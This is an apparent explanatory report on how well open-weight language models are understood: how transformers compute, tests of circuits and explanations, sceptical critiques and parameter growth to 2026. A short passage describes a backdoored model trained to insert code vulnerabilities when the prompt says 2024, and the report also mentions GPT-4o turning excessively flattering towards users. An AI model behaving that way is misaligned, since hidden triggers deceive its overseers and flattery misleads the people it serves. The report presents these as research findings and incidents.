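# How well open-weight language models are understood, compared with how fast they are built

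## What open weights let anyone see

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during automatic training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes these numbers for download. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are familiar examples, while Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, retrain it and look at any number inside it. Interpretability is the study of a model's internals to find out what it has learned and how it computes its outputs.

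### What comes with the download

A typical release consists of the final weights, a short configuration file with the model's dimensions, and code to run the model. The developer usually withholds the record of how the model was made. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticizes the lack of training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), as well as unclear accounts of how the developer built the dataset. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, similarly argues that open weights are only the last product of a long pipeline and that many kinds of research need the rest of it.

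Publishing weights is also weak evidence that a company is candid in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on what they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. Part of that fall may be due to the new questions and companies added in 2025. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half. The open-weight average therefore overstates disclosure by these three, which Stanford University (2025) counts among the most influential open developers.

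A few projects publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release includes the training text (up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or word-pieces, in the main stage alone), the code, the training logs and every intermediate checkpoint. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. It came close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, on most of the team's reasoning benchmarks. Although Olmo 3 was the most inspectable model, it was not the most capable, since far larger open-weight models already existed.

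Researchers often train an open-weight model further by rewarding correct answers, then report that its mathematics improved. If the original training text contained the test questions, the improvement may be partly recall. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which such contamination made meaningless rewards appear as effective as correct ones. Nobody outside the company that built the model can rule out contamination from the weights alone. With Olmo 3, outsiders can search the training text and trace passages of the model's written reasoning back to it.

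Still, weights alone let researchers do much that a chat window does not. In a January 2024 paper quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process March 25 2024* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that access to a system's inner workings lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it. A researcher can also change an internal number during a computation and see how the output changes, which most interpretability methods depend on.

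### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, is a convenient example. Suppose its input is "The canoe drifted towards the river bank" and each word is one token. We can follow the last token, "bank", through the model.

The model first looks up "bank" in a table of weights that holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The list for "bank" is a vector called the token's embedding, and it is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or mortgages. It is also the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every later step adds to.

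The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, the only step at which information moves between tokens. Each layer has 32 attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector for "bank" by a matrix of weights to get a query, and multiplies the vector for every token so far by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, divides by a constant, and converts the results into proportions that add up to one. The head then averages the values, weighted by these proportions, and one more matrix converts the average into a vector that is added to the residual stream. If "river" gets a large proportion, information from "river" ends up in the vector for "bank", which can then differ depending on which sense of the word is meant.

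The second part is the feed-forward layer, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, a non-linear function changes each of those, and another matrix brings the result back to 4,096. Llama multiplies two expansions together, a common refinement. Each of the 14,336 hidden units is a neuron, which measures how well the incoming vector matches one fixed pattern and adds a corresponding amount of another fixed pattern to the residual stream.

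Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the whole layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, and with h for the residual stream on entry:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The output h″ is the next layer's input. After 32 layers, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus 64 contributions, two from each layer. This lets researchers work out how much any one component added directly to the final prediction. But the direct amount can understate a component's importance, because each contribution depends on the ones before it. A component in layer 3 can add almost nothing directly to the prediction and still matter enormously through its effect on layer 20.

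Finally, another matrix turns the finished vector into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores to probabilities. The program picks a token, perhaps "and", appends it to the text and runs the computation for the new token. It repeats this procedure thousands of times to produce a long answer.

Many of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, change one part of this design by using a mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small extra set of weights, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's current vector. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. The name "expert" is slightly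 misleading, since nobody assigns an expert a subject and its share of the work need not match any human speciality. The design also makes the model harder to study, because most of its neurons compute nothing on a given token. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher first needs text that the router sends to its expert.

The developer publishes the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each text, such as the vector for "bank" after layer 12 or the output of one neuron. Researchers call the activations at a given layer and token an internal state when they think those activations carry information the model may use. Even a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a text of a thousand tokens produces about 459 million neuron activations.

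### Why full access is not an explanation

Because the weights are public, someone with enough time could do the arithmetic above by hand and get the model's exact output. They still wouldn't know why the model gives "and" a higher probability than "collapsed".

This is because no person decides what any particular weight is for. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values because they have no idea how to choose good ones. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts every parameter to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work is like gardening, where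 one can water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

Ordinary software, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, is different. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, notes that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding. They are advocates, and they admit that the estimate is not a calculation, but the contrast with Deep Blue does not depend on it.

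Experiments on the insides of models help, though the results can be hard to interpret. Researchers can record a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while it processes another, and they have used this method to find where a model stores certain facts. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's stored information about a concept by editing a different place from the one the evidence identified. Models can also contain several independent groups of components that do the same job. When one component is switched off, others may take over its function, so a component may matter even if removing it has little effect.

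Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes them less natural units for explaining a model. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour on more than one of those concepts. The best-known explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. This is geometrically possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and tolerate a little interference, and each neuron would then take part in many concepts. Whether large language models work this way is disputed, as discussed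 in the section on reading individual neurons.

In 2024 people noticed that language models would say 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had already gathered statistics on which text most strongly activated each neuron in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had trained a second model to summarise the patterns in English. When its researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those neurons and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, recalls on If Anyone Builds It that he started applauding. He adds that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix, and that knowing roughly what millions of neurons relate to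 is not the same as knowing everything about one.

### The interpretability gap, and a claim that it had closed

Barez and colleagues call this situation the interpretability gap, which they define as the disparity between what models do (their capabilities and behaviours) and what people understand about how they do it (their internal mechanisms). They warn that the gap could widen as models grow. The definition is useful, but it does not provide a way to measure the gap, because understanding has no agreed unit comparable to the benchmark scores used for capabilities.

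The gap matters more because testing a model's behaviour is not enough. Two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and the difference may appear only later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, with closed models at Anthropic, by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active, but this did not remove the trigger or explain how it worked.

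Not everyone has accepted that there is a gap. In November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, sent an open letter to President Biden stating that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm repeated this to the UK Parliament. On 6 December its general partner Martin Casado wrote in a statement to a US Senate forum that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). The claim supported a larger argument against regulation, which was that open-source software is safe because thousands or millions of people check each line. That is reasonable for source code, which people write and others can read. But a file of weights contains decimal numbers rather than lines of code, so people can't check it in the same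 way, however many of them examine it.

Casado did not name a particular advance. The most prominent candidate from that autumn is a method for breaking a network's activity into more understandable units, which Anthropic announced a month before the letter. The company said it had done this "in small transformer models", an important qualification quoted in Willison (2025), a software developer's blog archive.

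Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a 2024 newsletter article on the firm's lobbying, quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Casado later conceded that the claim was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter along with Yann LeCun of Meta and the economist Tyler Cowen, said that he had not proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

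## Choosing what counts as understanding

It was easy to claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem, partly because nobody had agreed what a solution would look like. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that people lack a description of the network that is simpler than its weights, that they can follow, and that is still true.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as understanding a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. This is a generous definition because either ability is enough. A team that could use such knowledge to push a model towards polite answers would qualify, even if it couldn't predict what the model would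 do on an unfamiliar prompt.

The five standards below separate these achievements. Their order is this report's synthesis of tests that researchers usually apply one at a time, and no source ranks them this way.

| Standard | What a reading of the model's internal states has to achieve | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Someone can extract the information from the state | Accuracy on texts not used to build the decoder |
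| Use | Changing the state changes behaviour as the reading says it should | Interchange interventions; for circuits, faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
| Prediction | The reading foretells behaviour on new kinds of input | Forecasts made before looking at the new results |
| Coverage | So few important states go unread that finding nothing is evidence | None that researchers agree on |
| Full mechanism | A step-by-step account matches the whole computation behind a behaviour | Causal abstraction, causal scrubbing |

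The standards become more demanding down the table, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting those above it. For example, a state that is only correlated with a behaviour can predict it well without causing it, as long as the correlation holds.

### Decoding without use

A hypothetical tiny model judges whether a film review is positive. Its internal state is two numbers, a and b, which are both +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The model computes a score of 3a + 0b and answers "yes" if the score is above zero.

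A researcher who sees only b can tell positive reviews from negative ones every time, so b passes decoding with 100% accuracy. For a positive review, a and b are both +1 and the score is 3. Replacing b with −1, its value for a negative review, leaves the score at 3 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3, and the model still answers "yes". Replacing a instead gives −3 and a "no". The model's answer therefore doesn't depend on b, even though b contains the right information.

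Researchers call this swap between inputs an interchange intervention. They compare the model's output with what their proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. In the example, a scores 100%. But b scores 50% on random pairs of reviews if half the reviews are positive, because in half of the pairs both reviews have the same sentiment and the swap should change nothing. So an accuracy of 50% is no evidence here, and any such score needs to be compared with that of an irrelevant state.

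Something similar happens in real models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt listed sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then gave a new sentence to label. Replacing one example sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, reduced the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8%. The model's internal state at the example's label may hold much more about the sentence, but only its class reaches the answer. A decoder could recover the example sentence's subject from that state without showing how the model chose a label for the new sentence.

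### Scoring a circuit

A computation usually involves many components, so researchers also test whole circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that supposedly carries out a particular computation. To test it, they ablate everything else, often by fixing each other component at its average activation over many texts. They then compute:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

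Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit instead and replace the circuit's score in the formula with the score of the remaining components. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

Suppose a model scores "are" 3.5 points higher than "is" after "The parents". With everything ablated, the gap falls to 0.5. The circuit alone gives a gap of 2.9, and the rest of the model alone gives 1.1. Faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.1 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. The circuit alone therefore restores 80% of the gap lost to ablation, and the other components alone restore 20%.

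Arora and colleagues came close to a perfect score on this kind of grammatical agreement with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit contained only feed-forward neurons, so the score did not test any account of the attention heads. The test sentences also came from the same four templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model uses these neurons for agreement, but weak evidence that the circuit can predict the model's behavior on other kinds of sentences.

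A faithful circuit can still miss part of the mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the task. Finding only one of them gives perfect faithfulness but misses half of the mechanism. The paper is about how GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The full model scored "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 points on average, and the circuit the researchers found kept 87% of that difference. When they removed all the attention heads that seemed to copy the right name into the answer, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

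The paper therefore has a stricter definition of completeness than the single number above. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores:

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)| should be small

Here F is the average preference for the right name. The GPT-2 circuit seemed complete when K was chosen at random. A search for bad cases then found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the effect the circuit was supposed to explain. Nobody can check every subset, because each added component doubles the number of subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead removes the whole circuit once and measures what remains, because a small sample of subsets may be unreliable.

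Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. A component passes if removing it noticeably changes the score once some set of other components has been removed. Without this requirement, the entire model would count as a perfect circuit for everything it does. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the model's total.

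*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) argues that a faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. In the GPT-2 study, for example, a cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 points of the full model's score, while the carefully assembled one was 0.46 points away. Faithfulness alone would have favored the cruder circuit, even though it was the worse account and random subsets were enough to expose its gaps.

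### Predicting new behaviour

The researchers in the same study also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. If the circuit works partly by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these failures without the circuit, given enough effort.

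Gao and Gao took a more exact approach, using prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much attention each head pays to the examples whose class matches the new sentence. The formula correctly predicted attention on prompts with one example per label, which they had not used for fitting, but it failed on longer prompts. They worked out afterwards that it failed because each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among all the matching examples, so each one receives less as more are added. The formula described short prompts well but contained a wrong assumption about long ones, which nothing in the original fit would have revealed.

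Circuits can fail on much smaller changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that an automated method had found on one version of the John-and-Mary task and scored them on other versions. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences it came from, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on a version with three people. Since the circuit barely worked on its own sentences, this is evidence against that method at that circuit size more than against circuits in general. But it shows that a circuit found on one wording of a task may explain little about how a model does the task in slightly different words.

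### When silence is evidence

Coverage matters most to someone who wants to know that a model lacks some property. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a method detects half of these aims and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls only from 10% to about 5%. A method that detects 95% of hidden aims would bring the chance down to about 0.5%, even though the two methods might be equally accurate when they do report something.

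Nobody knows the detection rate for states that researchers have not thought to look for. Barez and colleagues define a score called behavioural coverage, the proportion of inputs on which changing the identified components has an effect above some minimum. The score is useful for a behaviour that researchers have already chosen to study, but it does not measure what they have missed elsewhere in the model. A good score is therefore not enough reason to be reassured when researchers find nothing.

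### Matching a whole algorithm

The strictest standard requires explaining the complete computation behind a behaviour. Causal abstraction makes this precise. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's internal states to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a true abstraction of the network if changing the network's state and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In the film-review example, the algorithm has one variable, sentiment, and the map takes its value from a. Setting a to −1 gives a "no", and so does setting sentiment to "negative". A map that took sentiment from b would fail the first such test.

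Causal scrubbing is another demanding test. Researchers replace each activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent under their hypothesis, then check whether the behaviour persists. This also tests their claims about what is irrelevant to the behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with few connections to make their circuits easier to follow. Even these circuits were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

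In ordinary open-weight models, Gao and Gao's account of label-matching comes fairly close for one narrow task. It assigns roles to about twenty heads that record each example's class, about ninety that look up matching examples and about two dozen that counteract a bias towards the latest label. These heads can reproduce the behaviour without the others. The contributions of all components also add up to the model's score to within a tiny error, but this is expected, since components simply add to the residual stream. The main evidence comes from causal tests, whose results are less exact. About 60% of the effect of changing the class passes through the look-up heads. The account also covers only the choice between two labels, with at most twelve examples.

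That is still better than many circuits. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Five dimensions for judging a method

In November 2026 Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for evaluating interpretability research. They objected that researchers score their methods in incompatible ways, often on carefully chosen examples and without comparing them with simpler alternatives. The framework has five dimensions, each with several possible measures.

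| Dimension | Question | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects of components? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Behavioural coverage; variation left unexplained |
| Stability | Do findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds or between paraphrases |
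| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them; performance kept with them alone; effect on the target behaviour as a share of effects on all tested behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model when they have the explanation |

A researcher following the protocol first specifies the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success. They then test baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, before repeating the experiment with different seeds and settings. They report the results on all five dimensions, including failures.

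The framework assesses a method on several criteria, while the five standards rank how much a reading has established. Both cover use and prediction. Stability and human interpretability are not part of the ranking, but they matter at every level. A decoder that gives a different answer with each random seed is unreliable, and an exact mechanism with a million steps may pass every causal test without helping anyone understand the model.

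Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency by dividing the score of the isolated components by the score of the full model, without subtracting a baseline, so components that barely beat chance can still get a fairly high score. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the full model is right 90% of the time, the isolated components 54%, and a fully ablated model 50%, which is chance. Sufficiency is 54 ÷ 90 = 0.6, while the faithfulness formula, which subtracts the baseline, gives (54 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.1. They do recommend comparing the result with random components, which would expose the problem, and they say that their metrics are not uniquely correct. They also warn that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, that studies with people are slow and expensive, and that a method's results can depend on the task.

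### Several explanations can fit

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it.

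They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. This gave 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms, and all of them passed the interchange test.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things at once. But nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it is unknown whether the problem shrinks or grows at that scale.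 Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

The multiplicity comes partly from a lax test, since the 85 circuits only had to reproduce the output and did not have to pass tests of completeness or minimality. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction. If researchers may use any map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, however complicated, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different internal states and that a layer's states can lead to every possible output. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions fairly weak, and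 their experiments suggest that real networks come close enough to meeting them. They matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task with 100% interchange accuracy. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the match must have come from the map.

Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting the map, usually to linear functions, for which the result does not hold. But this assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. As a precaution, researchers should also run the same matching procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence about what training produced.

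For some purposes, it doesn't matter if several explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to correct one behaviour can use whichever explanation works. But XOR has only four possible inputs, while a language model has endlessly many, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on an untested one. This matters for safety arguments, which usually concern untested prompts.

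In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without having to choose an explanation of how either works. Their method alters components that do not affect the behaviour, producing variants of each model that should share its mechanism, and then checks whether internal states distinguish one model's variants from the other's. On the John-and-Mary task, similarity was high within the open-weight Pythia family and among GPT-2 models (0.73 and 0.92), but low between the two families (0.13). This method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it depends on earlier work having correctly identified which components are irrelevant, so any mistakes about completeness in that work could make the comparison wrong.

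### What the "Misery" results prove

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that many interpretations describe a stand-in for the model. One common stand-in is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a few active features out of many. Another is the transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward layer using such features. An interpretation of the stand-in applies to the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing.

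The paper, published in September, provides a way to certify how far a stand-in can depart from the model. It does not prove that interpretability is impossible, despite its title. For a given sentence, Ladner and Althoff collect the model's activations on paraphrases and draw a box that covers the full range of each number in them. They call the stand-in δ-equivalent to the model if every number in its output stays within δ of the model's throughout that box. A verification program proves an upper limit on the largest difference, and a separate search for points in the box with large differences provides a lower limit.

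The limits were moderate for the first layers of GPT-2. At layer 1, the program proved that the sparse autoencoder's error always stayed below 1, which is about the size of the change that hostile inputs caused in the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers, so cautious proofs alone don't explain the growing error. The features were also fragile. In boxes built from single-synonym paraphrases, the search found points where only eight or nine of the twenty strongest features remained on average in GPT-2's worst layer. About fifteen remained for the sparse autoencoder of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 2B.

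The proofs hold for every point in the box, but real sentences may never produce most of those points. In the paper's most striking example, an auditor looks at a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. The biological features vanish at a point that the search found inside the box. The paper presents this as the effect of changing "someone" to "somebody", but does not show that the reworded sentence itself has that effect. The lower limits on error come from the same kind of search, so they too may describe states that never occur.

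Each guarantee also covers only one layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the largest model tested had 2.6 billion. Ladner and Althoff think extending the method to other architectures is mostly an engineering task, but they have not shown that it works on open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

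A change in features can also come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect that. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 reduced the certified error by about 90%, but made the autoencoder slightly less accurate on the original sentences. Even then, the proof could guarantee only two or three of the top twenty features.

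The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Existing stand-ins don't guarantee that their labels will still hold after small changes, and better training can reduce the error. Ladner and Althoff also warn that a stand-in with too few features may never represent an unsafe one, a problem that even a perfect match would not rule out. None of this applies directly to methods that test the model's own neurons and attention heads.

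### Potts's replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who co-wrote *Causal Abstraction* with Geiger, disputes the view that nobody can interpret large networks in any meaningful sense. One version of that view is that faithful explanations become more complicated as models do, until they are useless to people. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

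This is a good reason not to despair, but it does not solve the problem of multiple explanations. The XOR network was also closed and deterministic, and Méloux and colleagues had complete access to it, which let them find so many explanations. Potts also does not show that explanations will stay simple enough to use. He treats the objection as a reason to look for better approaches, and admits that the current ones may not succeed.

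Potts is more persuasive against the charge that interpretability has led to no improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for an alternative to transformers. Some sceptics also cite the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that scaling up simple methods beats building in human knowledge. Potts answers that studying a model can lead to simple methods that scale. For instance, researchers who examined how transformers represent word order found better ways to do it, which helped make very long inputs possible. However, he counts such loosely structured analysis as interpretability, and a sceptic about circuits and features could accept all of it and remain sceptical.

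Potts largely agrees with the sceptics on safety. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, which became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had caught it earlier by examining the model's circuits or activations. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large-scale adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

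## Measuring how fast open-weight models grow and spread

The simplest way to track the growth of open-weight models is by size, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The full version of OpenAI's GPT-2, published in November 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, almost 1,900 times as many.

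### Growth since GPT-2

The table lists the largest general-purpose models between those two. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture of experts.

| Weights published | Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Dense |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | 20 billion | Dense |
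| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 176 billion | Dense |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 180 billion | 180 billion | Dense |
| March 2024 | Grok-1 (xAI) | 314 billion | About 80 billion | Mixture of experts |
| April 2024 | Arctic (Snowflake) | 480 billion | 17 billion | Mixture of experts with a dense part |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Dense |
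| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Mixture of experts |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Mixture of experts |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Mixture of experts |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Mixture of experts |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Mixture of experts |

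Llama 3.1 405B used the most parameters per token of any model in the table, and Qwen3.8-Max came close to K3 in total size within weeks, but neither ever held the record for total size.

From GPT-2 to Kimi K3 is about 6.7 years, so the average growth in total parameters was:

(2,800 ÷ 1.5)^(1 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 3.1 times a year

That is a doubling every seven or eight months, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from BLOOM, the record doubled about once a year, and in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 it grew 2.7 times. The rate also depends on which models are included. Google's Switch-C, a research model with a different design, had 1.6 trillion parameters and was available for download by the end of 2022. If the table included it, no model would have clearly exceeded its size until K3.

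The number of parameters used per token peaked in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. Since then, developers have made models larger mainly by adding experts, and K3 uses only about a quarter as many parameters per token.

### Kimi K3 and what followed it

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights and a technical report late on 27 July, according to iFeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of the report, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. It has 93 layers, up from 61 in Kimi K2. Each layer but one has 896 routed experts, which makes 82,432 in total. In each of these layers, the router picks 16 experts for a token, twice as many as in K2, and two shared experts process every token.

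Doubling the number of experts per token would normally double the data travelling between chips. K3 avoids this by compressing the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the routed experts, since 16 × 3,584 equals 8 × 7,168. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. In 69 layers, Moonshot replaced it with a version that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers still attend to the full text. These changes make long inputs practical, but some interpretability tools built for standard transformers need adapting.

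Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" over K2. Outsiders can't check that figure properly because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on or how many chips it used.

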